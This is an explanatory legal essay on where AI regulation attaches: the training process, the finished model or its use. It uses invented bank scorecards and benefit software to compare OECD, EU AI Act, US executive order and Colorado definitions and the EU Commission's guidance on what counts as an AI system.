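# Should AI safety rules attach to the trained model or to the process that produced it?

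## Three places a rule can attach, and six cases to test them

Law specific to artificial intelligence is recent. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body of mostly wealthy countries, adopted a definition of an AI system in 2019 and revised it in 2023, and legislators elsewhere have borrowed from it. The European Union passed its AI Act in 2024. In the United States, Presidents Biden and Trump have each issued executive orders on advanced AI models, and Colorado passed an AI statute in 2024 and replaced it with another in 2026. These texts place very different requirements on the people who build and use AI. They also differ in when those requirements begin to apply, which is the first thing a company needs to know to tell whether the law concerns it.

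### Triggers and duties

A rule of this sort has a duty, which is what somebody must do, and a trigger, which is the fact that makes the duty apply. In the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189*, the state's newer act, the trigger is a business using automated decision-making technology (ADMT) to "materially influence" a decision about somebody's job, loan, housing, education, insurance, health care or public benefits. The business must give notice beforehand, explain a bad outcome within thirty days, and on request offer a human review where that is commercially reasonable. Legislators could have changed either part without the other, by keeping this trigger but requiring a yearly audit instead, or by requiring the same notices for every system that learns from data.

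The EU changed one trigger and one duty in July 2026, in an amending regulation known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. The AI Act puts heavy duties on "high-risk" systems, and a system can become high-risk by serving as a safety component of a product. According to *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, a briefing by the law firm White & Case, software that only assists a user or improves performance no longer counts automatically as a safety component if its failure would create no health or safety risk. This change narrows the trigger without changing the duties. The amendment also softened the duty to train staff in AI. The same companies are covered, but they now have to take measures to support "AI literacy" rather than ensure a sufficient level of it.

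Triggers come in three kinds. A process trigger depends on how a system came about, for instance whether it learned its behaviour from data or how much computation its training used. A model trigger depends on the finished model, above all on what it can do. A use trigger depends on the job somebody gives the model, such as deciding on loans.

Rules can attach to how a system is used, as well as to the trained model or the process that produced it. People often frame the question as a choice between the last two, which is odd because much existing law applies based on use. The EU's list of stand-alone high-risk systems is a list of purposes, such as hiring, education and policing, and Colorado's 2026 act applies based on the decisions a system is used in. A rule triggered by use can cover software that nobody trained, and it can leave out the most capable model in the world if nobody uses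 that model for a purpose or decision the rule covers.

Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on June 2, 2026, is a nearly pure model trigger. Under the text in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), agencies assess the "advanced cyber capabilities" of AI models in a classified benchmarking process, and the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) determines which ones are "covered frontier models". The determination does not depend on how a developer built the model. Strictly, it also imposes no duty. Developers may volunteer to give the government access for up to thirty days before they release the model to other trusted partners, and the order disclaims any mandatory licence.

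A rule can be triggered by one thing and impose a duty about another. Colorado's rule is triggered by a system's use, but it also requires developers of covered systems to describe the categories of data used in training, as far as they know them. A single rule can also have different triggers for different parties. Since December 2, 2026, the AI Act has banned "nudifier" apps, which make sexual images of identifiable people without their consent. As the law firm Cooley describes the ban, a deployer (the party that uses a system) breaks it only by using a system for that purpose. A provider (the party that develops a system and puts it on the market) can break it without intending that use, if the images are a foreseeable and reproducible result of the system's design, training or capabilities and the safeguards are inadequate.

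### How a model comes to be

A model is a formula with adjustable numbers in it, which engineers call parameters or weights. A small one shows all the stages. Suppose a bank wants to estimate the probability *p* that an applicant will repay a loan. Logistic regression, a standard statistical technique, multiplies each fact about the applicant by a weight, adds up the results and squeezes the total into a number between 0 and 1:

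z = b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Let x₁ be the number of late payments and x₂ the years in the current job, with weights b₀ = 1, b₁ = −0.8 and b₂ = 0.1. An applicant with two late payments and six years in the job has z = 1 − 1.6 + 0.6 = 0, so p = 0.5. With only one late payment, z rises to 0.8 and p to about 0.69.

The weights normally come from training. The bank's analysts collect records of past loans, each with the borrower's details and whether the borrower repaid, and run a program that adjusts the weights until the formula gives the highest possible probability to what happened. The three resulting numbers are the learned artifact. They do nothing until somebody writes software to read an application form, apply the formula and show a loan officer the score. The model, that software and its interface make up the system. The final stage is use, when the bank picks a cutoff,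 perhaps 0.6, and some people get loans.

A large language model goes through the same stages on a much larger scale. Engineers write training code and gather an enormous body of text, and a program adjusts billions of weights or more until the model is good at predicting the next fragment of text. Further training on examples and ratings makes it useful as an assistant. A company then builds a product around the weights, with filters and access to other software, and customers use it. The difference in scale matters to a regulator because the bank can read its three weights and see what each one does, but nobody can do that with billions. Finding out what the large model can do therefore takes tests, which can miss things.

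A rule could attach at any of these stages. It could apply to the data, or to the training run, where the relevant facts, such as whether learning took place and how much computation it used, exist before the model has done anything. Biden's Executive Order 14110 worked partly this way, with reporting duties for models trained with more than a set amount of computation. Once the weights exist, a regulator can test them. A rule could also apply to the system built around the weights, since its designers choose the safeguards, or only when somebody uses the system on a real person.

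Different people hold the evidence at different stages. A developer knows how much computation it used, and a deployer knows what it uses the system for, which the developer may not know. Colorado's legislators allowed for this by requiring documentation from a developer only where it marketed, configured, sold or licensed the technology (or did something similar) for use in the decisions the act covers.

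### Six cases

Six examples make the differences between triggers easier to see. All are invented, though each has plenty of real counterparts.

1. The fitted scorecard: a bank estimates the weights of a logistic regression from its past loans and uses the score to help decide who gets credit. The whole model fits on one sheet of paper.

2. The committee scorecard: the bank uses the same formula, but a committee of experienced loan officers chooses the weights by discussion, without estimating anything from data. The committee may well settle on the same numbers.

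3. The benefit rules: programmers at a public agency turn the conditions for a benefit, such as an income limit, into software that grants or refuses each claim. People wrote every one of its decision rules.

4. The fine-tuned screener: a recruitment firm downloads an open-weight model, meaning one whose developer has published the parameters, and trains it a little further on old job applications. The result ranks candidates for employers who have never dealt with the original developer.

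5. The distilled model: a company trains a small model on the outputs of a much larger one, a technique known as distillation. The small model needs far less computation than the large one did and can inherit a good part of its ability.

6. The internal model: an AI company trains a very large model and never sells or releases it. Its own staff use it to write code and to do research.

The two scorecards isolate the effect of process. If their weights match, every applicant gets the same score from both, so a rule that treats them differently must depend on where the weights came from. The benefit rules extend this point, because software that has learned nothing can still cut off somebody's income.

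For the fine-tuned screener and the distilled model, it is hard to decide whose training counts. The recruitment firm did very little of the work that made its screener capable. The distilled model's own training run was small, but the model would be much worse without somebody else's earlier large run. The internal model has no customers and is not used to make decisions about consumers, so a rule triggered by a sale or a loan decision will not cover it, however capable it is.

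### The law in December 2026

The timetable in Europe has changed more than the substance. Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, the Digital Omnibus, entered into force on July 27, 2026. It delayed the duties on stand-alone high-risk systems from August 2, 2026 to December 2, 2027, and those on AI inside regulated products, such as medical devices, from August 2, 2027 to August 2, 2028. Cooley says the main reason was that the technical standards for demonstrating compliance were late. Cooley also lists August 2, 2030 as the date for high-risk systems meant for public authorities. Types of system already lawfully on the market when their date arrives can stay there without new duties until somebody significantly changes their design.

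The act's duties on providers of general-purpose AI models, meaning models that can perform a wide range of tasks, have applied since August 2, 2025, and the EU's AI Office has had its enforcement powers since August 2, 2026. Apart from the outright bans and some transparency rules, the rules that now apply attach to models. The rules for the long list of high-risk uses won't apply for another year.

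President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on January 20, 2025 (Counsel Stack, notes to *15 U.S.C. § 9401*). Its successor in this area, Executive Order 14409, is in force, but outsiders cannot see what triggers it. The order does not define a covered frontier model, a gap that the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) flagged for Congress in July. The White House finalized the testing framework in August but had not published it a month later, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. In mid-October, Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026) found it unclear which models the framework covered and called the arrangement a "de facto" licensing system despite the order's disclaimer. The order also does not specify what happens to a developer that declines to take part, which Arnold & Porter's *New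 Executive Order Marks a Shift Toward Hands-On AI Oversight* (2026) reads as leaving agencies room to build incentives.

Colorado's case is messier. Governor Jared Polis signed Senate Bill 24-205, which regulated "high-risk" AI systems, on May 17, 2024. By this spring it was due to take effect on June 30, 2026, according to Baker Botts' *xAI Sues to Enjoin Colorado's AI Act Before June 30 Effective Date*. xAI, which develops the Grok models, sued on April 9, and the federal government joined on its side two weeks later. The National Law Review called this the first federal move to invalidate a state AI law under President Trump's December 2025 executive order, which set up a task force to challenge such laws. On May 14 Polis signed Senate Bill 26-189, which replaced the older act before anyone had implemented it.

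The lawsuit continued after Colorado replaced the old act. On April 27 the court had barred the state's attorney general from opening any enforcement action or investigation under the 2024 act or any replacement from the same legislative session. The order, on the docket in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *xAI v. Weiser*, covers every violation up to fourteen days after the court rules on a motion for a preliminary injunction. As of November 16 the docket showed no such motion. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* gave June 11 as the deadline for filing one, but the order gives xAI 28 days from the final adoption of the state's implementing rules, which were still in draft at a public hearing on October 26.

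Senate Bill 26-189 should therefore take effect on January 1, 2027, but it will probably go unenforced for a while, since only the attorney general can enforce it. It is unclear how much of the suit will survive, because the federal complaint attacks the 2024 act's duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination, which the 2026 act dropped.

Congress could still override the states. In June, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released a draft bill that would pre-empt state laws on AI development for three years, according to GovTech's *Proposed Federal AI Bill Would Pre-empt States for 3 Years* (2026). Because it covers laws on "development", the bill would most clearly pre-empt state laws with process or model triggers, and much less clearly a law about a lender's decisions.

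| Instrument | Date | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| OECD definition of an AI system | 2019, revised 2023 | Current; not binding in itself |
| EU AI Act | 2024, amended July 2026 by Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 | Partly in application; high-risk duties start December 2, 2027 (stand-alone systems) and August 2, 2028 (AI in regulated products) |
| Executive Order 14110 | October 30, 2023 | No longer in force since January 20, 2025 |
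| Executive Order 14409 | June 2, 2026 | In force; voluntary; testing framework still unpublished in mid-October |
| Colorado SB 24-205 | May 17, 2024 | Gave way to SB 26-189 without ever being implemented |
| Colorado SB 26-189 | May 14, 2026 | Takes effect January 1, 2027; court order in *xAI v. Weiser* suspends enforcement |

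## The inference test in OECD, EU and US definitions

Software that ranks job applicants can fall outside the EU AI Act even though hiring is on the act's list of high-risk uses, because the list covers only software that meets the act's definition of an "AI system". According to the European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025), the definition also limits which software the act's bans cover.

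Whether software meets the definition depends heavily on how developers built it, even though the definition seems at first to describe a finished system. The reason is the verb "infers", which the OECD added in 2023 and the EU adopted.

### Four versions of one definition

*Lineage Entries* (Custis, Walker and colleagues, 2026), a set of expert commentaries from Aspen Digital, traces the American and European definitions back to the OECD's text of May 2019. Congress copied the OECD's core sentence almost word for word into the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020 and added a second sentence about how AI systems work. That definition is now in the U.S. Code (2024) at 15 U.S.C. § 9401(3). The OECD revised its own text in November 2023, and EU legislators put the new wording, slightly rearranged, into Article 3(1) of the AI Act.

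All four versions begin with a "machine-based system". They then differ:

| | OECD 2019 | 15 U.S.C. § 9401(3) | OECD 2023 | AI Act, Article 3(1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objectives | "for a given set of human-defined objectives" | Same | "for explicit or implicit objectives" | Same as OECD 2023 |
| What the system does | "make predictions, recommendations, or decisions" | Same, plus "abstract such perceptions into models through analysis in an automated manner" | "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs" | Same as OECD 2023 |
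| Kinds of output | Predictions, recommendations, decisions | Same | Adds "content" | Same as OECD 2023 |
| Effect | "influencing real or virtual environments" | Same | "can influence physical or virtual environments" | Same as OECD 2023 |
| Autonomy | "varying levels of autonomy" | No mention | Systems vary in autonomy and in "adaptiveness after deployment" | "varying levels of autonomy"; "may exhibit adaptiveness after deployment" |

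Taken literally, the 2019 text covers almost any program that produces a score or a decision for a purpose people have chosen, whether or not the program learned anything. Both of the bank's scorecards qualify, as do the hand-coded benefit rules, since refusing a claim influences a real environment.

The 2023 revision extended the OECD definition to systems whose objectives nobody wrote down. The OECD's explanation at the time gave ChatGPT as an example, since its objectives come partly from imitating human text and partly from further training on human feedback. An objective can also be implicit in rules. A driving system might have a rule to stop at red lights but no stated goal of avoiding accidents, even though that is why its designers wrote the rule.

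Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face and a contributor to *Lineage Entries*, thinks this change made the definition worse. She finds the idea of an implicit objective unclear and objects that the revision removed the human developers. The OECD holds that the development of any AI system still goes back to a person, even where its objectives are implicit. That may be right, but readers have to learn it from the OECD's commentary because the definition no longer mentions people.

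The OECD regards generated text and images as technically a kind of prediction, recommendation or decision, so it saw adding "content" to the definition as only clarifying that generative AI was covered. The US definition still lacks the word. In his commentary on that definition, Nathan Walker argues that it covers generative models anyway because they work by prediction, but he would prefer that Congress add the word to settle the point.

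Under the sentence that Congress added, AI systems use inputs to perceive environments, to turn those perceptions into models "in an automated manner", and to use "model inference" to formulate options. If the second part refers to training, it is a process test, which the fitted scorecard passes and the committee scorecard fails.

That reading is uncertain for two reasons. The middle part could equally describe a robot in operation, which builds a model of the room from its sensor data. The whole sentence may also be a description rather than a condition, since it follows the one that states what the term "means". The answer matters beyond one statute because, by Walker's count, Presidents Biden and Trump used the definition in six executive orders between 2023 and 2025. Congress did at least use different words for the two steps, saying that the system abstracts a model and then uses it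 for inference, whereas the OECD's 2023 text has only one verb.

### Two meanings of "infer"

Machine learning engineers use "inference" for the step in which a finished model turns an input into an output, as when the bank's formula takes an applicant with two late payments and six years in the job and returns 0.5. Statisticians also use the word for working backwards from data to a model, as when the bank's analysts derive the weights from past loans. Both scorecards perform inference in the engineers' sense every time somebody applies for a loan, but only the fitted scorecard involved inference in the statisticians' sense, when the analysts derived its weights before the bank scored anybody.

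The OECD first used "infer" as engineers do. In its 2023 explanation, a system infers how to generate outputs when it receives an input and "computes an output by processing the input through one or more models". Its example was a neural network that classifies the object in a picture by passing the pixels through its layers. Read this way, "infers" excludes hardly anything that "make" had allowed, because any software containing something a lawyer could call a model passes the test.

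The OECD (2024) extended the meaning of "infer" in an explanatory memorandum published on March 5, four months after the revision. The OECD's *What is AI?*, a post on the memorandum's main points, says that inference generally means producing an output, typically after deployment, but that the definition uses the verb more widely, "also referring to the build phase", when somebody derives a model from inputs or data. The words "how to" make this plausible, because building a model determines how it will compute outputs.

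The OECD counts training data as input, along with any knowledge, rules and code that people put into a system during development. The phrase "from the input it receives" therefore covers more than the input to a working system, such as a loan application or a question typed into a chatbot, which readers may think of first.

The word "also" in the OECD's sentence leaves open whether a system must infer in both senses or only one. The rest of the OECD's commentary favours the broader reading, that one is enough. It allows for models "developed manually or automatically", whereas Congress wrote only of an automated manner. It also describes the chess computer Deep Blue as drawing its good moves largely from its ability to reason about future play, although engineers gave Deep Blue the rules of chess and it did not learn the game from its own experience. The OECD says that its definition is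 deliberately inclusive and that governments may need additional criteria when they apply it in particular contexts.

Recital 12, part of the EU AI Act's explanatory preamble, includes both senses of inference. It covers the process of obtaining outputs and the capability "to derive models or algorithms, or both, from inputs or data". In paragraphs 28 to 31 of its guidelines, the European Commission assigns obtaining outputs mostly to the use phase and deriving models mostly to the building phase. It then concludes that "infers how to generate outputs" in Article 3(1) refers to the building phase. In that phase, the Commission looks at whether the builders used what it calls an AI technique. It takes its list of techniques from Recital 12, which names machine learning approaches that learn from data, and logic- and knowledge-based approaches that infer from encoded knowledge.

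The definition appears to describe what software does, but it includes a test of how people made it, so it can cover one of the bank's scorecards and not the other. Learning from data does not guarantee coverage, since the Commission also excludes some simple systems that did learn. An inspector could not determine whether a scorecard is covered by examining the finished product, because only the bank's records, or somebody who was there when it was made, can show where the weights came from.

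The Commission's guidelines are loosely drafted on whether inference includes the building phase. Paragraph 29 describes a building phase in which a system "derives outputs" through AI techniques, although building produces a model. Paragraph 31 makes the weaker claim that inference, broadly understood, encompasses the building phase. The guidelines are not binding, and only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the act authoritatively. A company could cite the present tense of "infers" to argue that Article 3(1) concerns operation alone, but it would have to explain away recital 12. The building-phase reading therefore seems more likely to survive in court, though this will remain uncertain until a case arrives.

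Mitchell makes a more basic criticism of "infers". She argues that outside technical writing the word suggests a mind that reasons, and that many things people call AI do not infer in either the ordinary or the technical sense. Her examples include Deep Blue and ELIZA, an early rule-based chatbot. Yet a traditional weather forecasting system, which runs on equations from physics, meets the definition because it turns sensor readings into predictions that affect what people do. She also objects that the definition leaves out training data. This omission is odd given the OECD's own commentary, which treats the building phase as half of what "infers" means.

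The shared wording does not settle whether a system like Deep Blue counts as AI. The OECD uses Deep Blue to illustrate AI reasoning, Mitchell says it cannot infer, and the Commission gives a similar chess program as an example of software outside the definition.

### The seven elements in the EU guidelines

The Commission divides Article 3(1) into seven elements: a machine-based system, autonomy, adaptiveness, objectives, inference, outputs, and influence on an environment. They need not all be present throughout a system's life. A model that learned only during development and has not changed since can still be part of an AI system.

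The requirement that a system be machine-based excludes no software. The Commission reads it to cover quantum computers and even biological systems, provided they can compute. The autonomy requirement excludes little more. It rules out systems that people operate entirely by hand, but a program passes if it produces the output by itself, even if a clerk types in every input. The public agency's benefit rules would pass, since the software grants or refuses the claim without anyone dictating the answer. A Council of the EU draft from October 2022 replaced "a certain level" of autonomy with "elements" of it. The Commission calls autonomy a necessary condition but also says that the capacity for inference is key to bringing it about, so autonomy adds little as a separate test.

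Adaptiveness means that a system keeps learning while in use, as a music recommender might. The act's definition uses "may exhibit", so a system without adaptiveness can still be an AI system.

Nearly all software has an objective, explicit or implicit. The Commission distinguishes a system's objective, which is internal to the system, from its intended purpose, which depends on the setting in which the provider means people to use it. An office chatbot may have the objective of answering questions about a set of documents accurately, while its intended purpose is to help one department with its work. The objectives element of the definition therefore cannot replace a trigger based on how a system is used.

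The output requirement does not by itself separate AI from other software, as the Commission more or less admits. Programs have made predictions for decades, and non-AI systems also produce recommendations. The Commission still tries to distinguish AI systems by their ability to handle complex patterns and generally give more nuanced results. That is a claim about capability, and the text of Article 3(1) does not require complexity or nuance. The requirement that outputs can influence an environment is almost as easy to satisfy, because the environment can be virtual and includes data flows.

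That leaves inference, which the Commission calls a "key, indispensable condition", to decide nearly every case. The Commission also warns against applying the definition mechanically and says that no exhaustive list of what is in or out is possible. The uncertainty matters little to most companies, since the vast majority of AI systems carry no duties under the act. It matters a lot to a company whose software does something on the high-risk list, because whether the software counts as AI determines whether the company faces a full set of duties or none under that part of the act.

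### The annex of techniques

The first draft of the AI Act explicitly defined AI partly by how a system was developed. The Commission's proposal of April 2021 covered software "developed with one or more of the techniques and approaches" in an annex, provided it could also generate outputs for objectives set by people. The Council working paper *Artificial Intelligence Act (Articles 1-29, Annexes I-IV)* (2021) reproduces the clause alongside comments from Hungary, Ireland and France. Stanford HAI's *The European Commission's Artificial Intelligence Act* (2021) lists the techniques as machine learning, logic- and knowledge-based approaches, and a third category that includes statistical approaches and Bayesian estimation (a way of updating estimates as data come in). The third category also included search and optimisation methods.

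Under that annex, the fitted scorecard was plainly AI, because estimating a logistic regression is a statistical approach. Much ordinary office software could also have counted as AI. The Commission would have been able to amend the list by delegated act, without a full new law, to keep up with technology and the market.

The member states' governments, negotiating in the Council of the EU, found this too broad. The position they agreed in late 2022, the Council's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2022), deleted the annex and the Commission's power to update it. The stated reason was that the definition should give clear enough criteria for "distinguishing AI from more classical software systems". Statistical approaches lost their separate category, leaving only machine learning and logic- and knowledge-based approaches.

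The narrowing was smaller than it sounds, because a new recital in the Council's draft brought most of the discarded category back as machine learning. The recital described learning as optimising a model's parameters from data, and its examples of machine learning included logistic regression and Bayesian estimation. Two other parts of the draft lasted longer. One was the statement that a system using "rules defined solely by natural persons to automatically execute operations" is not AI. The other was the verb "infer", which the Council used in a recital about AI systems a year before the OECD put it into its definition. The OECD and the EU may well have borrowed from each other, and the OECD said it wanted its 2023 update to help align the rules then under discussion in the EU and Japan.

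By contrast, the European Parliament's position of June 2023, as quoted in National Law Review's *European Parliament Agrees on Position on the AI Act*, covered a machine-based system that operates with varying levels of autonomy and can "generate outputs such as predictions, recommendations, or decisions". It did not use the word "infers" or mention techniques, so the article itself contained no process test. The amendments that the European Parliament (2024) later published in the EU's Official Journal also replaced the recital about an updatable list with a call for close alignment with international organisations, to ensure legal certainty and wide acceptance. Members still wanted to distinguish AI from simpler software, and a recital named learning, reasoning and modelling as the distinguishing characteristics. But they worried about excluding simple methods, and another recital warned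 that knowledge-based approaches, Bayesian estimation and decision trees could also create legal gaps, particularly in combination with machine learning.

Negotiators agreed in December 2023 to follow the OECD's approach, again to separate AI from "simpler software systems", according to the Council's press release *Artificial intelligence act* (2023). By then the OECD's definition included the word "infers", as the version quoted in eucrim's *Spotlight AI Act* confirms. The final article has no list of techniques, as Parliament wanted. The Council's two families of techniques and its exclusion of human-defined rules went into recital 12, which the Commission later drew on for its guidelines.

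The act therefore still relies on a list of techniques, but the list is in a recital, which guides interpretation and creates no duties of its own. The list is shorter than in 2021, and the Commission can no longer amend it by delegated act. The final recital also omits the Council's examples, which left the Commission to address logistic regression in its guidelines.

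## Regression models and hand-coded rules under the inference test

Banks had a practical reason to care how the Commission would read "infers". Annex III of the AI Act lists stand-alone high-risk uses, including AI systems meant "to evaluate the creditworthiness of natural persons or establish their credit score", which lenders often do with logistic regression. The law firm DLA Piper (2026) reports that this entry has been a significant focus for the sector. If a fitted formula is an AI system, its provider will probably face the full set of high-risk duties from December 2027. Otherwise, the entry misses much of the credit scoring that lenders do.

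### One formula with two histories

The bank's two scorecards are the cleanest test of this. Let both of them now estimate the probability p that an applicant will default, using the same formula as before to get p from z:

z = −2 + 0.9 × missed payments − 0.3 × years in job

An applicant with two missed payments and three years in the job has z = −2 + 1.8 − 0.9 = −1.1, so p is about 0.25. If the bank refuses anyone with p above 0.20, this applicant gets no loan. With one missed payment instead of two, z is −2, p is about 0.12, and the bank lends.

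For the fitted scorecard, a program chose the three numbers. It tried out weights on past loans, added up a penalty of −ln(p) for each borrower who defaulted and −ln(1 − p) for each who repaid, and kept the weights with the smallest total. With the weights above, a past borrower with the same record as our applicant adds about 1.39 to the total after a default and about 0.29 after repayment. For the committee scorecard, loan officers agreed that a missed payment matters about three times as much as a year in the job, and wrote down the same numbers. The bank installs the same software in both cases, and the applicant gets 0.25.

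Recital 12 excludes systems based on "rules defined solely by natural persons" from the definition of an AI system. This clearly covers the committee's formula. It also covers the benefit rules, even though Annex III lists systems that public authorities use to judge who is eligible for essential public assistance. The act's high-risk rules therefore don't protect someone who loses their income to a programming mistake in the benefit rules, because people wrote those rules. The fitted scorecard comes from a method that learns from data how to achieve an objective, which is how the recital describes machine learning. On the act and the recital alone, the scorecard looks like an AI system, but the Commission's guidelines cast doubt on this.

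### Paragraph 42 and logistic regression

In paragraphs 41 to 51 of its guidelines, the European Commission describes four groups of systems that may fall outside the definition, some because they infer only "in a narrow manner". Regression appears in the group for "improving mathematical optimization". Paragraph 42 excludes systems used to improve optimisation, or to speed up and approximate established methods "such as linear or logistic regression methods". The Commission says these models can infer but do not go beyond "basic data processing", and suggests that many years of settled use may be a sign of this.

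Banks read the paragraph as excluding regression from the act. The German insurance and banking industries welcomed that exclusion in a statement on the Bundestag's lobby register, and Bertuzzi (2025), in *AI developers, users see guidelines on EU’s definition of AI system*, also reported it as an exclusion, one the banks had asked for. If the Commission meant this, it had changed its mind quickly, because two months earlier Bertuzzi (2024) had reported, in *Inside the financial sector's uphill battle to escape the EU's AI Act*, that the Commission told national governments it considered these techniques to be AI.

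On a narrower reading, the paragraph exempts only software that helps another calculation run faster. The Commission's own examples fit this reading better. Two of them, neither of which scores people, are a machine learning component that approximates cloud physics in a weather simulation and a system that predicts traffic on a satellite network so the operator can allocate bandwidth.

In *AI system definition guidelines fail to provide clarity* (2025), the Irish Council for Civil Liberties (ICCL), a campaigning organisation, argues for the narrow reading. It relies on paragraph 45, where the Commission contrasts adjustments that improve a system's computational performance with adjustments to its decision-making model. ICCL concludes that logistic regression is in scope whenever somebody uses it to judge people's eligibility, because that involves adjusting a decision-making model.

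Poretschkin (2026), a computer scientist, argues in *When Do Data-Driven Systems Exhibit the Capability to Infer?* that paragraph 42 does not make sense as written. Under recital 12, the capacity to infer is what takes a system beyond basic data processing, yet the Commission says that regression has this capacity and is still only basic data processing. Fitting a regression is also itself an optimisation, a search for the smallest total penalty, so it is hard to say what it would mean for a credit model to "improve" or "accelerate" one. Neural networks get their weights by minimising a penalty too, so if that were enough to put a system outside the definition, the definition would exclude all machine learning.

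ICCL calls the appeal to long use "bizarre", though the law firm blog Data Protection Report suggests that the act may be aimed at new technologies whose risks people do not yet understand well. But a method's age indicates little about the risk of a particular model. A lender can apply a decades-old formula to data it bought last month about its customers' phones. Neural networks themselves go back to the 1950s.

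The narrow reading fits the words and the examples better, but the banking industry believes it won the wide one, and the Commission has done little to correct that belief. The disputed explanation was still in the guidelines when the Commission formally adopted them on July 29, 2025, almost six months after ICCL's criticism.

### Rules that experts write

The Commission treats hand-coded software less consistently than regression. Under paragraph 46, basic data processing means following fixed instructions without "learning, reasoning or modelling" at any stage. The examples are database software that finds everybody who bought a product last month, ordinary spreadsheets, and a program that averages a survey. Paragraph 47 adds charts of past sales, provided the software doesn't recommend which products to promote. The benefit rules fit paragraph 46 fairly well because they check an income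 against a limit.

Paragraph 39 supports the opposite conclusion. In it, the Commission describes the second family of AI techniques in recital 12, logic- and knowledge-based approaches, and its leading example is the early expert system for medical diagnosis. Engineers interviewed doctors, encoded their knowledge, and had the program draw conclusions from a patient's symptoms. People supplied all of that knowledge, just as they supplied the benefit rules.

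One could still defend the distinction by saying that software infers when it combines rules to reach conclusions nobody wrote into it. An expert system usually keeps its rules apart from an inference engine, a program that chains them together. If one rule links a fever and a stiff neck to suspected meningitis, and another links suspected meningitis to a particular test, the engine will recommend the test for a patient with a fever and a stiff neck, although nobody wrote a rule linking those symptoms to the test. This is a reasonable account of "infer", but it has awkward results. The public agency could write its benefit conditions as a series of if-statements or store them in a commercial rules engine. Every claimant would get the same answer either way, but only the second version could count as AI.

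Paragraph 48 then undermines this by excluding "classical heuristics", such as a chess program that uses minimax. Minimax works through possible moves and replies, scores the resulting positions with a formula that people wrote, and picks the move that leaves the program best off against the strongest reply. This reasoning goes well beyond what the programmers put in. Minimax is also a search method, and the Commission lists search methods among knowledge-based AI techniques in paragraph 39. The Commission excludes such programs because they do not need to learn from data, but the diagnosis systems didn't need to either. In paragraph 55 the Commission also mentions "certain non-AI medical device expert systems", without explaining how they differ from the ones it counts as AI.

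Data Protection Report finds no "obvious underlying logic" to the Commission's examples. Its best guess is that simple rules fall outside the definition of an AI system and complex ones fall inside it, whoever wrote them. If so, the Commission is using a complexity test that Article 3(1) doesn't contain, and an inspector would apply it to the finished software rather than to the way it was built.

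The same confusion affects the committee scorecard. It encodes the knowledge of experienced loan officers much as a diagnosis system encodes the knowledge of doctors, so a refused applicant's lawyer could cite paragraph 39 to argue that the act covers it. The argument would probably fail, since a weighted sum does not chain inferences together. But if a regulator accepted it and also took the banks' view of paragraph 42, the committee's formula would count as AI and the one a computer learned from data would not.

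### Exclusion by performance

Paragraphs 49 to 51 exclude "simple prediction systems" for a different reason. A system may technically use machine learning and still fall outside the definition if its performance "can be achieved via a basic statistical learning rule". Most of the Commission's examples use a past average as the prediction, such as forecasting tomorrow's temperature from last week's mean, or the time a help desk will need from the times it needed before.

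Suppose one in ten of the bank's borrowers defaults. The equivalent rule gives every applicant a probability of 0.10, which is correct on average but useless for choosing between them. The scorecard gives our applicant 0.25, and gives somebody with no missed payments and five years in the job about 0.03. Statisticians compare such models by the area under the curve (AUC), the chance that a randomly chosen defaulter gets a worse score than a randomly chosen borrower who repaid. The flat 0.10 rule has an AUC of 0.5, the same as random guessing. Credit scorecards commonly do much better, so going by the Commission's examples, neither of the bank's scorecards qualifies for this exclusion.

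But the wording is much broader than the examples. The Commission doesn't define a basic statistical learning rule, and many statisticians would say logistic regression is one. The exclusion would then also cover any neural network that a regression could match on the same data. A provider would have to train a second model to find out whether its first one counted as AI, and the answer could change from one dataset to the next. Alcarva (2026), in *Algorithmic Fairness as a Risk-Management Problem in Banking and Insurance*, tested both methods on 20,000 applications to a Southern European online lender. The neural network reached an AUC of 0.792, against 0.734 for logistic regression, but another lender's data might show no gap.

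A performance test measures only how well a system performs, regardless of how it was built or how it is used. It adds a small model-based trigger to a definition that otherwise depends mostly on process. Its advantage is that it gives both scorecards the same answer, since identical software performs identically. But it is a poor way to identify harmless software. A lender that scored everybody by the average default rate in their postcode would be using a very basic rule, and it would turn away careful borrowers in poor districts.

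### How banks actually build scorecards

The bank's fitted scorecard is simpler than most real ones, because regression is usually the last of several steps. Poretschkin built two realistic scorecards from a public dataset of 150,000 borrowers to see at which steps inference happens. For both, Poretschkin sorted the facts about each borrower into bands (such as income from 3,000 to 5,000), turned each band into a number according to how well it separates defaulters from other borrowers, fit a logistic regression, and converted the result into points.

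For the semi-automated scorecard, a decision tree algorithm searched the data for the best cut-offs between bands, and a second program chose which facts to include by adding whichever one improved the model most. For the manual scorecard, people set the cut-offs using tables of default rates and kept the facts that passed a fixed threshold of predictive value.

The results are nearly interchangeable. On borrowers held back for testing, the semi-automated scorecard had an AUC of 0.8517 and the manual one 0.8502. A borrower with one recent payment 30 to 59 days late loses 13 points on the semi-automated card and 14 on the manual card. With two or more such late payments, the loss is 28 or 29 points. The largest visible difference is in income, which the algorithm divided into eight bands and the people into five.

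Poretschkin grades systems by how far data shape the rule that turns inputs into outputs:

- Level 0: people fix the whole rule in advance.
- Level 1: people choose the form of the rule, and data supply the numbers in it, as in plain logistic regression.
- Level 2: data also select among options that people listed, such as which facts go into the formula.
- Level 3: data determine the structure of the rule, as when an algorithm grows a decision tree.
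- Level 4: the system also learns how to represent its inputs, as neural networks do.

A workflow takes the level of its highest step, so the semi-automated scorecard is at Level 3 and the manual one is at Level 1. The bank's fitted scorecard is also at Level 1. The committee scorecard and the benefit rules are at Level 0, which is certainly outside the act. Poretschkin thinks Levels 3 and 4 are inside the act and finds it unclear whether Levels 1 and 2 are. The framework doesn't cover the knowledge-based systems in paragraph 39.

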